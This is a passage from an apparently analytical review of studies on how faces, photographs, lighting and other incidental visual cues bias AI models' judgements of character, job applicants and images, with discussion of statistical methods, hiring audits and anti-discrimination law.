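In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) avoided the problem with licences by using mostly computer-generated faces. They ran seven experiments on GPT-4o, then repeated two of them on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each trial the model saw two faces and had to choose one, and the order of the faces varied across trials. A model that ignored the faces would choose each one about half the time.

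Psychologists had designed the faces for earlier research on people. They collected ratings of many faces, identified the features of shape and skin texture that went with high ratings for competence or trustworthiness, and then distorted a set of base faces by varying degrees to add or remove those features. Lehr and colleagues took ten base faces for each trait and made three pairs from each face, with the two versions 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the scale of distortion. The two versions look similar at 2 standard deviations, but the difference is obvious at 6.

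GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face as the more competent person in 87.8% of 600 trials, and the more trustworthy-looking face as the more trustworthy person in 72.7% of another 600. Its choices became less consistent as the faces became more alike. For trustworthiness, the figure fell from 97% for the most different pairs to 68% for the middle group and 53% for the most similar, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Lehr and colleagues take this gradual decline as evidence that GPT-4o had not memorised the faces with their ratings, since a model that had memorised them would separate similar faces as easily as different ones. When they asked GPT-4o to identify each face, it usually recognised the face as computer-generated but never named the research it came from.

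GPT-4o showed the same preferences with related words. It chose the expected face in 74.6% of trials about traits such as "smart", "hardworking" and "careless", and in 73.3% of trials about traits such as "warm", "sincere" and "selfish". It chose the expected face more often for good traits (about 80%) than for bad ones (about 72%).

Lehr and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five that people had judged to look nice and five that they had judged to look mean. GPT-4o picked the nice-looking monkey as the more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. Its training data is very unlikely to contain labelled examples of this kind, so the result suggests that it applies something learned from human faces to a new species. However, the significance test treats the 150 trials as independent, although they involve only ten animals. One or two monkeys with a striking expression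 could account for much of the result.

**Crimes.** Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7% of trials, and in 91.1% when the gap between the faces was widest. The researchers had first tested a larger set of accusations and dropped those that GPT-4o refused to answer. The percentages therefore describe its choices when it answers, not how often it would refuse such questions.

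In the last experiment on GPT-4o, the researchers asked the model which person to hire as president of a large university, whose technology start-up to invest in, and who should manage their retirement savings. They asked the three newer models the same questions. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face.

| Model | Who is more competent? All pairs | Who is more competent? Most similar pairs | Whom to hire or fund? All pairs | Whom to hire or fund? Most similar pairs |
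|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

All three newer models relied on the face more than GPT-4o did when they gave advice on hiring and investment. They did so even though they reason in writing before they answer, which one might expect to help them notice that a face doesn't show how well someone would manage a pension. When asked directly about competence, Claude relied on the face about as much as GPT-4o, and the other two relied on it more. This is good evidence that the bias in *Beauty and the Bias* is not limited to small models, at least for judging character from faces.

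The percentages measure how consistently a model prefers certain faces more than how strongly it prefers them, because the two faces in a pair differ in almost nothing except the features under test, and the model knows nothing else about either person. GPT-5's 97% could reflect a large preference for competent-looking faces or a slight one applied consistently. A difference in qualifications might easily outweigh a slight preference.

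Refusals were rare in these experiments. Only Claude has missing trials, with 529 recorded for the hiring and investment questions where the other models have 540. One likely reason refusals were rare is that the prompts told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain. Lehr and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments without that instruction. A model that prefers to decline when it has only a face to go on might behave much better in ordinary use than it did here.

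### Whether attractiveness was involved

Lehr and colleagues describe their faces by how competent or trustworthy they look. They do not list attractiveness among the features they varied, but it may have varied anyway. The competence faces come from the work of Oh, Buck and Todorov, who found in *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces* (2019) that making a face look more competent also changed its attractiveness. They then built a second set of faces that held attractiveness constant. In that set, the faces that looked more competent also looked more confident and more masculine.

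Lehr and colleagues do not specify in their paper's main text which set the models saw. If it was the first, the models may have been choosing the better-looking person. If it was the second, attractiveness can't explain the result, and masculinity is a likely cause. A masculinity bias would matter to employers because a model trained to avoid openly preferring men might still prefer faces with masculine features. Either way, the experiments show that looks change a model's judgement, but not how much of the change is due to attractiveness bias.

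These judgements are also weak evidence for a halo. "Smart" and "hardworking" are close in meaning to "competent", and a person who looks untrustworthy by definition looks more likely to commit fraud. To demonstrate a halo, the researchers would have needed to ask whether the competent-looking people also seemed kinder or more honest.

Commercial models seem able to judge attractiveness much as people do. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes a test in which ChatGPT chose the more attractive, dominant or trustworthy face from each of 360 pairs. It agreed with human ratings more than 85% of the time overall, and nearly every time for attractiveness. A model that judges attractiveness this reliably has the information needed for a halo effect, though that information might not affect its other judgements.

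### Whether models are more biased than people

Lehr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people who had rated the same faces for competence from 1 to 9. They used a standard method to convert people's ratings into expected choices, and estimated that people would pick the more competent-looking face in about 63% of the trials, while GPT-4o picked it in 87.8%. When GPT-4o rated the faces on the same scale, the degree of distortion explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with less than 4% of the variation in people's.

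Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the gap between GPT-4o and people may come from the greater uniformity of the model's ratings, rather than from the model exaggerating a human prejudice. The human ratings come from many people with different tastes, while the model's come from one system that answered the same question 50 times for each face. Disagreement between people adds variation that the distortion can't explain, even if each person is strongly influenced by faces. Lehr and colleagues also found that people often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o gave the extreme faces its highest ratings, continuing the trend in the human data further than people do.

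When human interviewers have different prejudices about faces, a job applicant who makes a poor impression on one may do well with another. But if many companies use the same model, the applicant meets the same preference at each of them.

### Valence and dominance

People's ratings of faces on many traits tend to group along two dimensions. Ratings for trustworthy, friendly and responsible go together on the dimension psychologists call valence (roughly, how good or bad a person seems), and ratings for aggressive and forceful go together on dominance. *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) tested whether ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the same structure, and compared them with human ratings from several regions of the world.

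The study used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of traits that accounts for the most variation between faces, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. If a rater had only a general opinion of each face, a single component would account for nearly all the variation. If ten traits all correlate with each other at 0.2, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 28% of the variation, and if they correlate at 0.6, it accounts for 64%.

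The structure of the models' ratings closely matched that of human ratings. The traits lined up with valence and dominance, as the theory predicts, although the analysis also found a third component. The models' ratings therefore can't be reduced to one overall impression of good or bad. The analysis doesn't show whether a halo contributes to the valence dimension, because a strong first component only summarizes correlations.

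### Lighting and expression

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) studied features other than attractiveness that vary between photographs. They calculated how close words for traits from social psychology lay to pictures of faces in the image encoder CLIP. The faces were artificial, so the researchers could change one feature at a time, including age, gender, race, expression and lighting.

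This method avoids two difficulties in the other experiments. CLIP doesn't write answers, so it can't refuse, and its scores vary continuously, so it doesn't have to choose between "honest" and "sleazy". But a closeness score is less direct evidence of how a system would make decisions. A face may lie slightly nearer to the word "friendly" without any system that contains CLIP treating the person differently.

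Expression affected CLIP's social judgements more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. A change of expression may be fair evidence for a judgement such as "friendly", but lighting has nothing to do with a person's character. Hausladen and colleagues warn that a study that doesn't control for such features may reach the wrong conclusion about bias. For instance, if the photographs of one group are darker, a researcher may mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of race.

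*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* found human-like judgements of trustworthiness only in the versions of CLIP trained on the most data.

In both large experiments on character, the two faces in each comparison had the same or nearly the same lighting, and the expressions were neutral or computer-generated. Applicants' own photographs vary much more. One person may send a smiling studio portrait and another a dim phone picture, and a grader may respond to those differences as well as to the faces. A real application also contains evidence about the applicant, which neither experiment supplied. Nisbett and Wilson would therefore have called the results a weak halo effect. Studies with résumés can test whether the face still affects a model's judgement when the model has better evidence.

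## Ranking job candidates

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) attached pictures to fictional job applications to test whether a picture still changes a grader's verdict when the grader has a résumé to judge from.

### Résumés with pictures attached

The applications were for three jobs at a fictional technology start-up: an app interface designer, a backend developer (who builds the parts of an app that users don't see) and a regulation specialist. For each job, GPT-4o wrote one middling and one weak résumé. Kim and colleagues left out strong applicants because their qualifications might have decided the outcome regardless of the picture. They also removed names and made up the employers and universities.

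Each model read the job description and the résumé, rated the applicant from 1 to 5 on ten questions, for a possible total of 10 to 50, and explained its ratings. Two questions were about education, two about experience, three about skills, and three about character and fit with the company. Kim and colleagues first recorded each model's ratings for the résumé alone, then added a paragraph about a hobby, a social-media-style picture, or a silent five-second clip of a mock video interview, and compared the totals. They made 200 hobby paragraphs, 3,000 pictures and 120 clips.

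The pictures showed White, Black and Asian men and women in 25 settings, including a photographer's studio, an office, a restaurant and a hiking trail. Software kept the faces consistent while changing the surroundings. GPT-4o then checked each face for features such as wrinkles and the width of the nose, and only those whose overall looks it rated "superior" stayed in the experiment. The experiment can test whether a smart backdrop improves judgements of what is on the résumé, which would be a kind of halo effect. It can't reveal an attractiveness bias, because all the applicants were good-looking.

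The table below shows how much the total rating changed when a picture accompanied the résumé. The averages and counts come from the results Kim and colleagues list for each setting.

| Model | Average change | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Settings classed as a halo, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.74 | -0.24 (cooking) | +1.93 (office) | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.46 | +0.34 (music) | +2.57 (studio) | 1 |
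| InternVL2.5 26B | -0.69 | -0.79 (running) | -0.58 (ocean) | 0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | +0.43 | -0.20 (running) | +1.03 (working in a café) | 9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.31 | +3.46 (snowboarding) | +5.70 (rooftop) | 11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | +1.84 | +0.88 (reading documents) | +2.82 (business travel) | 23 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | +1.51 | +0.41 (cooking) | +2.56 (giving a talk) | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | +0.71 | -1.44 (office) | +2.31 (hiking) | 5 |

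The baseline had no picture, so these changes include the effect of adding any picture at all. LLaVA-OneVision 72B added 5.7 points for a formal portrait on a rooftop and 3.5 for a picture of someone snowboarding, so most of the increase seems to come from simply having a picture. InternVL2.5 26B subtracted 0.6 to 0.8 points whatever the picture showed. GPT-4o was more sensitive to the setting, adding 1.7 to 1.9 points for portraits in a studio, an office or a lobby, and almost nothing for pictures of gardening or playing music.

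Which of these figures matters depends on whether the employer requires photographs. If they are optional, an applicant who doesn't send one starts about four points behind with LLaVA-OneVision 72B. If everyone must send one, those four points cancel out, and only differences between photographs can affect the ranking. The gap between the best and worst settings is about 2.2 points for both LLaVA-OneVision 72B and GPT-4o, although the average change is nearly six times as large for LLaVA.

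The ratings on separate questions are better evidence of a halo effect than the totals. With the rooftop portrait, LLaVA-OneVision 72B raised its ratings by an average of 0.77 points per question on education, although the degree on the résumé had not changed, 0.59 on experience, 0.58 on skills and 0.42 on character and fit. GPT-4o's response to the office portrait is easier to defend. Its ratings rose by only 0.08 points per question on education and 0.15 on experience. The largest part of the total increase, 0.86 points out of 1.93, came from the three questions about skills, one of which asks about the applicant's "overall professional impression". A portrait in formal clothes is arguably evidence on that question, so the picture may have had little effect on GPT-4o's view of the applicant's actual skills.

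Most models responded less to the hobby paragraphs than to the pictures. GPT-4o's total changed by between -0.3 and +1.0 points, depending on the hobby. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. It lowered its total for every hobby, by 3.1 points for singing and 4.7 for baking. These drops are odd because Kim and colleagues had asked for paragraphs that made the applicant sound disciplined and ambitious, although they had also screened out any that seemed to show job-relevant skills.

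The video clips showed a White man in an office, a café or a house. GPT-4o-mini added 2.0 to 2.5 points for these clips, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash subtracted 0.3 to 1.0. Again, adding a clip usually changed each model's scores more than changing the room did.

### When a higher score counts as a halo

Kim and colleagues do not count every change in the ratings as a halo effect. They require evidence that the model relied on irrelevant information, and they look for it in the model's written explanation. A small language model turns each clause of the explanation, and each part of the résumé, into a vector. For each clause, the researchers find the part of the résumé with the most similar vector and call this similarity s. The irrelevance score is

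I = mean over all clauses of (1 - s)²

A clause that closely repeats the résumé (similarity 0.8) contributes 0.04, while a clause about something else (similarity 0.3) contributes 0.49. An explanation with only these two clauses has an irrelevance score of about 0.27.

The next step is a mediation analysis, which treats the irrelevance score as an intermediate variable between the picture and the rating. Let X be 1 if the application includes a picture and 0 if it doesn't, let M be the irrelevance score, and let Y be the total rating. The analysis fits two equations:

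M = constant + aX + error

Y = constant + cX + bM + error

The picture changes the irrelevance score by a, and each unit of that score changes the rating by b, so the indirect effect is ab. The direct effect, c, is the rest of the picture's effect on the rating, so the total effect is ab + c. For example, if a is 0.05, b is 24 and c is 0.8, the indirect effect is 1.2 points and the total effect is 2.0 points.

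Kim and colleagues count a case as a halo effect only if the total and indirect effects are statistically significant and the direct effect is not, a pattern called complete mediation. They exclude partial mediation, where the direct effect is also significant, because irrelevance may not be the only explanation. By this rule, 64 of the 200 combinations of model and setting show a halo effect.

Under this rule, whether a picture counts as having a halo effect can depend on the size of the experiment, because a direct effect may miss significance simply when there are too few trials. Suppose the estimate of c in the example is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.5. It is then 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant and the picture counts as having a halo effect. With four times as many trials, the standard error would fall to about 0.25 and the same c would be significant. The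 picture would then no longer count, although the model had behaved in exactly the same way. Some of the published classifications look arbitrary for this reason. An office portrait raises InternVL2.5 8B's total by 0.47 points and counts as a halo effect, while a studio portrait raises GPT-4o-mini's by 2.57 and does not.

It is also unclear why a direct effect should be evidence against a halo effect. The researchers chose pictures that were irrelevant to the job, so a rise in the education rating is an error whether or not the explanation mentions the picture. Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. A model that behaved like them would raise its ratings and then justify them entirely from the résumé, and this test would miss the halo effect. The questionnaire lists the explanation after the ratings, so a model that answers in that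 order gives its ratings before it explains them.

The experimenters also controlled which applications had pictures but not how irrelevant the explanations were, so something else could affect both the explanation and the rating. For example, a model might write that an applicant lacks the five years of experience the job requires. This criticism is relevant, but it comes from the job description and may not closely match anything on the résumé. If such criticisms are common in explanations of low ratings, b will partly reflect them. The raw change in each rating is easier to interpret if the comparison is between two pictures.

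### Other experiments on applications with photographs

A small pilot by Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, suggests that some models may largely ignore a photograph when they have written qualifications. The researchers planned to have leading multimodal models assess the same candidates as human participants, and first attached deliberately out-of-place pictures to test whether these affected the models' judgements. The models could identify the pictures when asked directly but did not consistently use them in their hiring judgements, so the researchers dropped the plan. They treat the pilot as a technical check rather than as evidence, but it contrasts with Lehr and colleagues' experiments, in which commercial models chose whom to hire from faces alone.

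In the main experiment, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. Everyone read the same qualifications in the same order, but the photographs varied by group. One group saw eight profiles with ordinary faces, another saw retouched versions of the same faces, and a third saw eight AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. On a seven-point scale, the AI-generated faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness and the ordinary ones 2.99.

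Despite this large gap, the profiles with AI-generated faces scored only 0.16 points higher for hireability and 0.13 for trustworthiness, also on seven-point scales. Participants recommended 84.8% of them for interview, compared with 82.5% of the profiles with ordinary faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The halo effect may therefore be small when people have qualifications to read. The two sets of faces were also not matched for race, and the AI-generated ones may have looked artificial, so the sets differed in more than attractiveness.

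All participants also assessed the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with the eight profiles. Those who saw AI-generated faces rated these candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and recommended 72.5% of them for interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary faces. Retouched faces had no such effect, but the retouching was too slight for a fair comparison. A ranker that reads many applications in one prompt might show the same effect.

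The attractive faces came from a larger study of image generators. Alvero and colleagues gave 27 generators prompts such as "a Nigerian female doctor", without mentioning looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points out of 7. Automated measures also rated the generated faces of Black people as less attractive than those of White people, and the gap was larger than among real photographs. An experimenter who uses generated headshots to test for racial bias could therefore be varying attractiveness as well as race.

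That caution applies to *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), which used generated headshots to study how a person's gender and race affect résumé scores. It used US population statistics to build 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that age, education, experience and names are related much as they are among real workers. Four multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored images of the résumés from 0 to 100, with and without a headshot.

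Yu and colleagues also split an effect into paths. For example, men might score higher than women because they have more years of experience, which an employer may be entitled to consider, or because of their names and addresses, which only hint at who the applicant is. Any remaining difference is the direct effect of gender. Adding headshots noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The models already showed direct effects in many cases without headshots, so the photographs often made an existing bias worse. The prompts for the headshots specified age, race and gender but not attractiveness, hairstyle or glasses, so the study can't separate the effects of those features from the effects of demographics.

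In both résumé experiments on models, each applicant got a separate score, so a ranker that compares applicants directly may behave differently. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes an earlier study in which language models favoured résumés with female names in head-to-head comparisons but came closer to parity when they assessed each résumé alone. The paper's own tests used text without photographs. In decisions such as promotions and university admissions, most of the 20 models tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an experiment that compares photographs should show each pair in both orders.

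### Video interviews in commercial use

Before multimodal models became widely available, companies were already selling software that judged applicants on video. In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) tested one such system from Retorio, a Munich start-up that estimates personality from short videos. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable to AI* reports that putting on glasses changed an applicant's personality scores and that a bookshelf in the background improved the applicant's prospects. BR's reporters also got different scores when an actress wore a headscarf.

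These demonstrations involved few people, and they don't show how often such changes would keep someone from getting a job. But they are simple counterfactual tests, and a measure of personality should not depend on furniture. Visitors can try something similar with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, which scores their personality from a picture and lets them see how the score changes with the lighting, a pair of glasses or an artificial filter.

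Retorio advertises an accuracy of about 92%, but defines accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of hundreds of people who watch a short video of a stranger. If most viewers think that a man in front of a bookshelf looks conscientious, the system is counted as accurate when it rates him as conscientious, whether or not he is. Averaging many viewers removes individual quirks, as Retorio points out, but it preserves any bias that most viewers share, including the attractiveness halo.

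HireVue, a large American provider of video interviews, used to analyse applicants' facial expressions. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's claims to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" were unproven. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had given up facial analysis. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, it had already stopped in March 2020, after its own research found that analysing pictures no longer added much to what it could predict from applicants' words. That finding concerns usefulness rather than fairness, but it weakens the case for accepting a risk of bias. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still analysing intonation and behaviour.

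A single test of glasses or a bookshelf can't show how a system treats thousands of applicants. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) proposes using counterfactuals more systematically to look for bias in personality scores from video interviews.

### Why averages across jobs can mislead

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a hiring system in use, analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of the employer's current staff from those of other people, then recommended the applicants whose results resembled those of the staff. The system used no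 photographs or video, so the study does not concern looks, but it is relevant here for what it shows about checking a hiring system for bias.

US regulators compare groups with an impact ratio, which is the share of a group's applicants who are selected divided by the highest share for any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant suggests adverse impact. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold.

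Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, since US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, even after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions. This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

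The average can hide this. Suppose a system recommends 70% of one group and 50% of another for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to both types of job, the system recommends 60% of each group overall. The ratio of the two groups' recommendation rates is then a perfect 1, but it is only 0.71 within each type of job.

The same thing could happen with photographs. A formal portrait might help applicants for sales jobs and harm applicants for programming jobs, and a test that averaged the two would show no effect. Kim and colleagues' totals average three jobs and two levels of résumé, so a small change in the total doesn't prove that the effect was small for every job.

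Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often the same person is rejected for every position they apply to. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so a candidate rejected by one company was also rejected by the others using the same model. A shared preference about faces could also lead to the same person being rejected everywhere.

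### What the law covers

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires many employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which creates the problem that Bommasani and colleagues describe.

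A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule in an audit at the median but fail it at the cutoff the employer uses. In the earlier example, half the applicants gain 0.2 standard deviations from a cue. About 54% of them and 46% of the others then score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the shares are the 11.7% and 8.3% calculated earlier, and the ratio is 0.71.

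None of these audits would find an attractiveness bias, because the auditor has no record of how applicants look. Employers have little legal reason to collect one in most of the United States. As Yu and colleagues note, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but does not mention appearance. An unattractive applicant may still have a legal claim if the bias also works against a protected group. For example, a grader that gives higher scores to people with smooth skin may disadvantage older applicants, and another federal law protects workers aged 40 and over.

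Some places ban discrimination based on appearance. Washington, DC, protects "personal appearance", France protects physical appearance, and the Australian state of Victoria protects physical features. Michigan and New York City have narrower laws that cover height and weight. An applicant in Washington or Paris could in principle challenge a grader for an attractiveness halo itself, but would first have to find out that the photograph had affected the score. This is difficult because a rejected applicant can't normally submit the same application again with a photograph of a different face.

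Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned workplace systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too, so a tool that reports that a candidate seemed nervous in a video interview is likely to be illegal. The ban doesn't clearly cover a tool that calls the same candidate conscientious, because conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion. It also doesn't cover a general-purpose model that gives a higher competence score to an applicant with a better photograph.

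Such tools fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Providers will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using it. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act does not name attractiveness among the biases that providers must look for, so a provider could test thoroughly for differences by sex and race without testing whether an applicant's photograph affects the result.

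## Scoring images and documents, and choosing among products

When a model judges a picture, a scanned page or a product listing, the evidence and the incidental cues are in the same image. The cues therefore can't be removed beforehand, the way an employer can take photographs out of job applications before a model reads the rest. For example, a grader checking whether a generated picture shows the three flamingos its prompt asked for should not give a picture with four flamingos a higher mark because it is well lit.

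### Matching pictures to prompts

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether graders give a picture a higher score after an edit that doesn't change its content. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model, another name for a multimodal model.) They used DALL-E 3, an image generator, to make a set of 500 pictures called FRAME, with 100 each of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To get bad matches as well as good ones, they altered details of some prompts before generating the pictures. A prompt for three flamingos drinking in a meadow might become one for four flamingos in a rainforest. People then scored how well each picture fitted its original prompt, averaging 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight multimodal models scored the pictures from 0 to 5, before and after the edits.

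Hwang and colleagues describe the task as judging the match between text and image, but they told the models to consider each picture's "quality, coherence, and relevance". A clearer picture might reasonably score higher on quality, so a small rise in the score is not necessarily a mistake.

The table shows the results for the 100 pictures of people, the only ones that got a beauty filter. The contrast edit is gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the middle tones of a picture more than its blacks and whites.

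| Grader | Original score | Change with beauty filter | Change with brightness edit | Change with contrast edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.65 | -0.6% | +4.2% | +2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.55 | +2.9% | +3.9% | +2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | -8.3% | -2.2% | +3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.32 | -0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.14 | +3.2% | +4.9% | +4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.67 | +3.8% | +15.8% | +9.8% |
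| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 2.72 | +2.6% | +6.6% | +2.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 3.57 | -4.2% | +7.0% | +4.5% |

Percentages make some of these changes look larger than they are. LLaVA-1.5's 15.8% rise is only 0.1 points out of 5, because its original scores were so low. The largest change in points is LLaVA-OneVision's rise of 0.25 with the brightness edit.

The comparison between edits is also uneven. For brightness and contrast, Hwang and colleagues tried 16 settings and reported the most effective one for each model and type of picture. Picking the best of 16 produces an apparent rise even if no setting has any effect. If chance moved a model's average score with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the best of 16 independent tries would come out about 0.09 points too high, which matches the average rise across the eight models with the brightness edit. The real chance variation may be smaller,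 so brightness could still have an effect, but the small rises are hard to trust. In 6 of the 40 combinations of model and picture type, the most effective "brightness" setting darkened the picture, which is hard to explain as a preference for a more pleasing look.

The beauty filter had a single setting, so its results don't have this problem. With the filter applied, four models gave higher scores and the other four gave lower ones, and the average score fell by less than 0.01 points. Hwang and colleagues emphasize the rises, most of which were in open models, and warn that graders may reinforce a preference for filtered faces. However, the scores from GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision each fell by more points than any other model's scores rose. If models had a general halo effect, giving better marks to whatever looks nicer, most of the eight should have given higher scores.

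There are other possible reasons for the lack of a clear effect. The filter was GFPGAN, which restores blurred or damaged faces, and the paper gives no human ratings of whether it made the people more attractive. The pictures show up to five people dancing, typing or riding bicycles, so many of the faces may be small. Still, attractiveness seems to matter much more when the question is about the person than when it is about the picture. LLaVA-1.5 was also tested in *Beauty and the Bias*, where a beauty filter changed about one in six of its answers about a person's traits. Here the filter added 0.02 points to its score out of 5.

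Graders can also overrate a picture for reasons that have little to do with beauty. Hwang and colleagues got some of their largest effects from edits such as writing the prompt on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models whether images made a persuasive case for a message, using 562 image-message pairs on which four human raters had clearly agreed. The models called too many images persuasive. Among the images that people had found unpersuasive, GPT-5's errors were not noticeably linked to how colourful or bright a picture was, and only weakly linked to how varied its colours were. But the odds of an error were about 2.2 times as high when the picture showed an object named in the message. GPT-5 may have given images credit just for being on topic, but the evidence is only correlational because Park and Kim did not edit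 the images.

### Graders that overlook the picture

A grader that pays little attention to a picture will seem unaffected by how the picture looks. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models for this inattention. Each of their 1,804 samples contains a question and an answer written by another model, and most also include an image needed to check the answer. The models marked each answer from 1 to 10, then marked it again after Lee and colleagues removed or replaced part of the input.

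When the change removes evidence, a good grader should lower its mark. The benchmark measures this as

sensitivity = mean of max(y - ŷ, 0)/(y - 1)

where y is the original mark and ŷ the mark after the change. A sensitivity of 0 means that marks never fall, and 1 means that they always fall to the minimum. Answers that already had the minimum mark don't count.

When a black rectangle replaced the image, average sensitivity was 0.287, so an answer that first earned 9 would lose 2.3 of the 8 points it could lose. GPT-5.1's sensitivity was 0.192, so the same answer would lose about 1.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro did far better, with a sensitivity of 0.912 and a loss of 7.3 points. When an unrelated picture replaced the image, average sensitivity rose to 0.516, but GPT-5.1's was still only 0.296, while Claude Opus 4.5's was above 0.95.

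The original test required models to mark answers about missing pictures, which arguably cannot be done sensibly, so Lee and colleagues repeated it on three models with the option of declining. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases. In the cases it did mark, its sensitivity to missing inputs was 0.15, down from 0.22 in the original test.

The benchmark also includes changes to the image that should not affect the mark. Here the measure is stability:

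stability = mean of 1 - |y - ŷ|/(largest possible change)

The average stability was 0.835. For an answer originally marked 7, which could change by at most 6 points, that is a change of about one point. The figure doesn't show whether marks rose or fell, so it can't reveal a preference for better-looking pictures. It also includes the models' ordinary inconsistency. Their marks for the same input had an average variance of 0.8 between runs, which alone could produce differences of about a point. LLaVA-Critic 7B's result is more informative because its marks hardly varied between runs. Its stability was 0.869, so the edits to the picture did have some effect on its marks.

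The text that accompanies an image can also affect a model's verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that, with the image, question and answer unchanged, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted models' average judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

An experimenter who finds that an image's appearance doesn't affect its score should also test a change that ought to affect it. If the score stays the same when a flamingo is removed from the picture, a score that stays the same when the lighting changes isn't evidence that the grader is fair.

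### Coloured words

The colour of a word is an incidental cue that an experimenter can change without changing the content. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short sentences that mixed good and bad words, such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design." They made 37 images of each sentence, one entirely in black and 36 in which either the good words or the bad words had one of six colours at one of three intensities. They then asked four small open models to label the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.

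To measure the effect, they count a positive label as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as -1. The bias for a colour condition c is

B_c = mean label in condition c - mean label in black

If 21 of the 100 sentences go from negative to positive and the others stay the same, the bias is 0.42. The table gives the largest shift in each direction across the 36 conditions. The range is the distance between those two shifts, and the last column gives the range for a second set of longer sentences.

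| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | +0.42 | -0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2 8B | +0.16 | -0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna 7B | +0.06 | -0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
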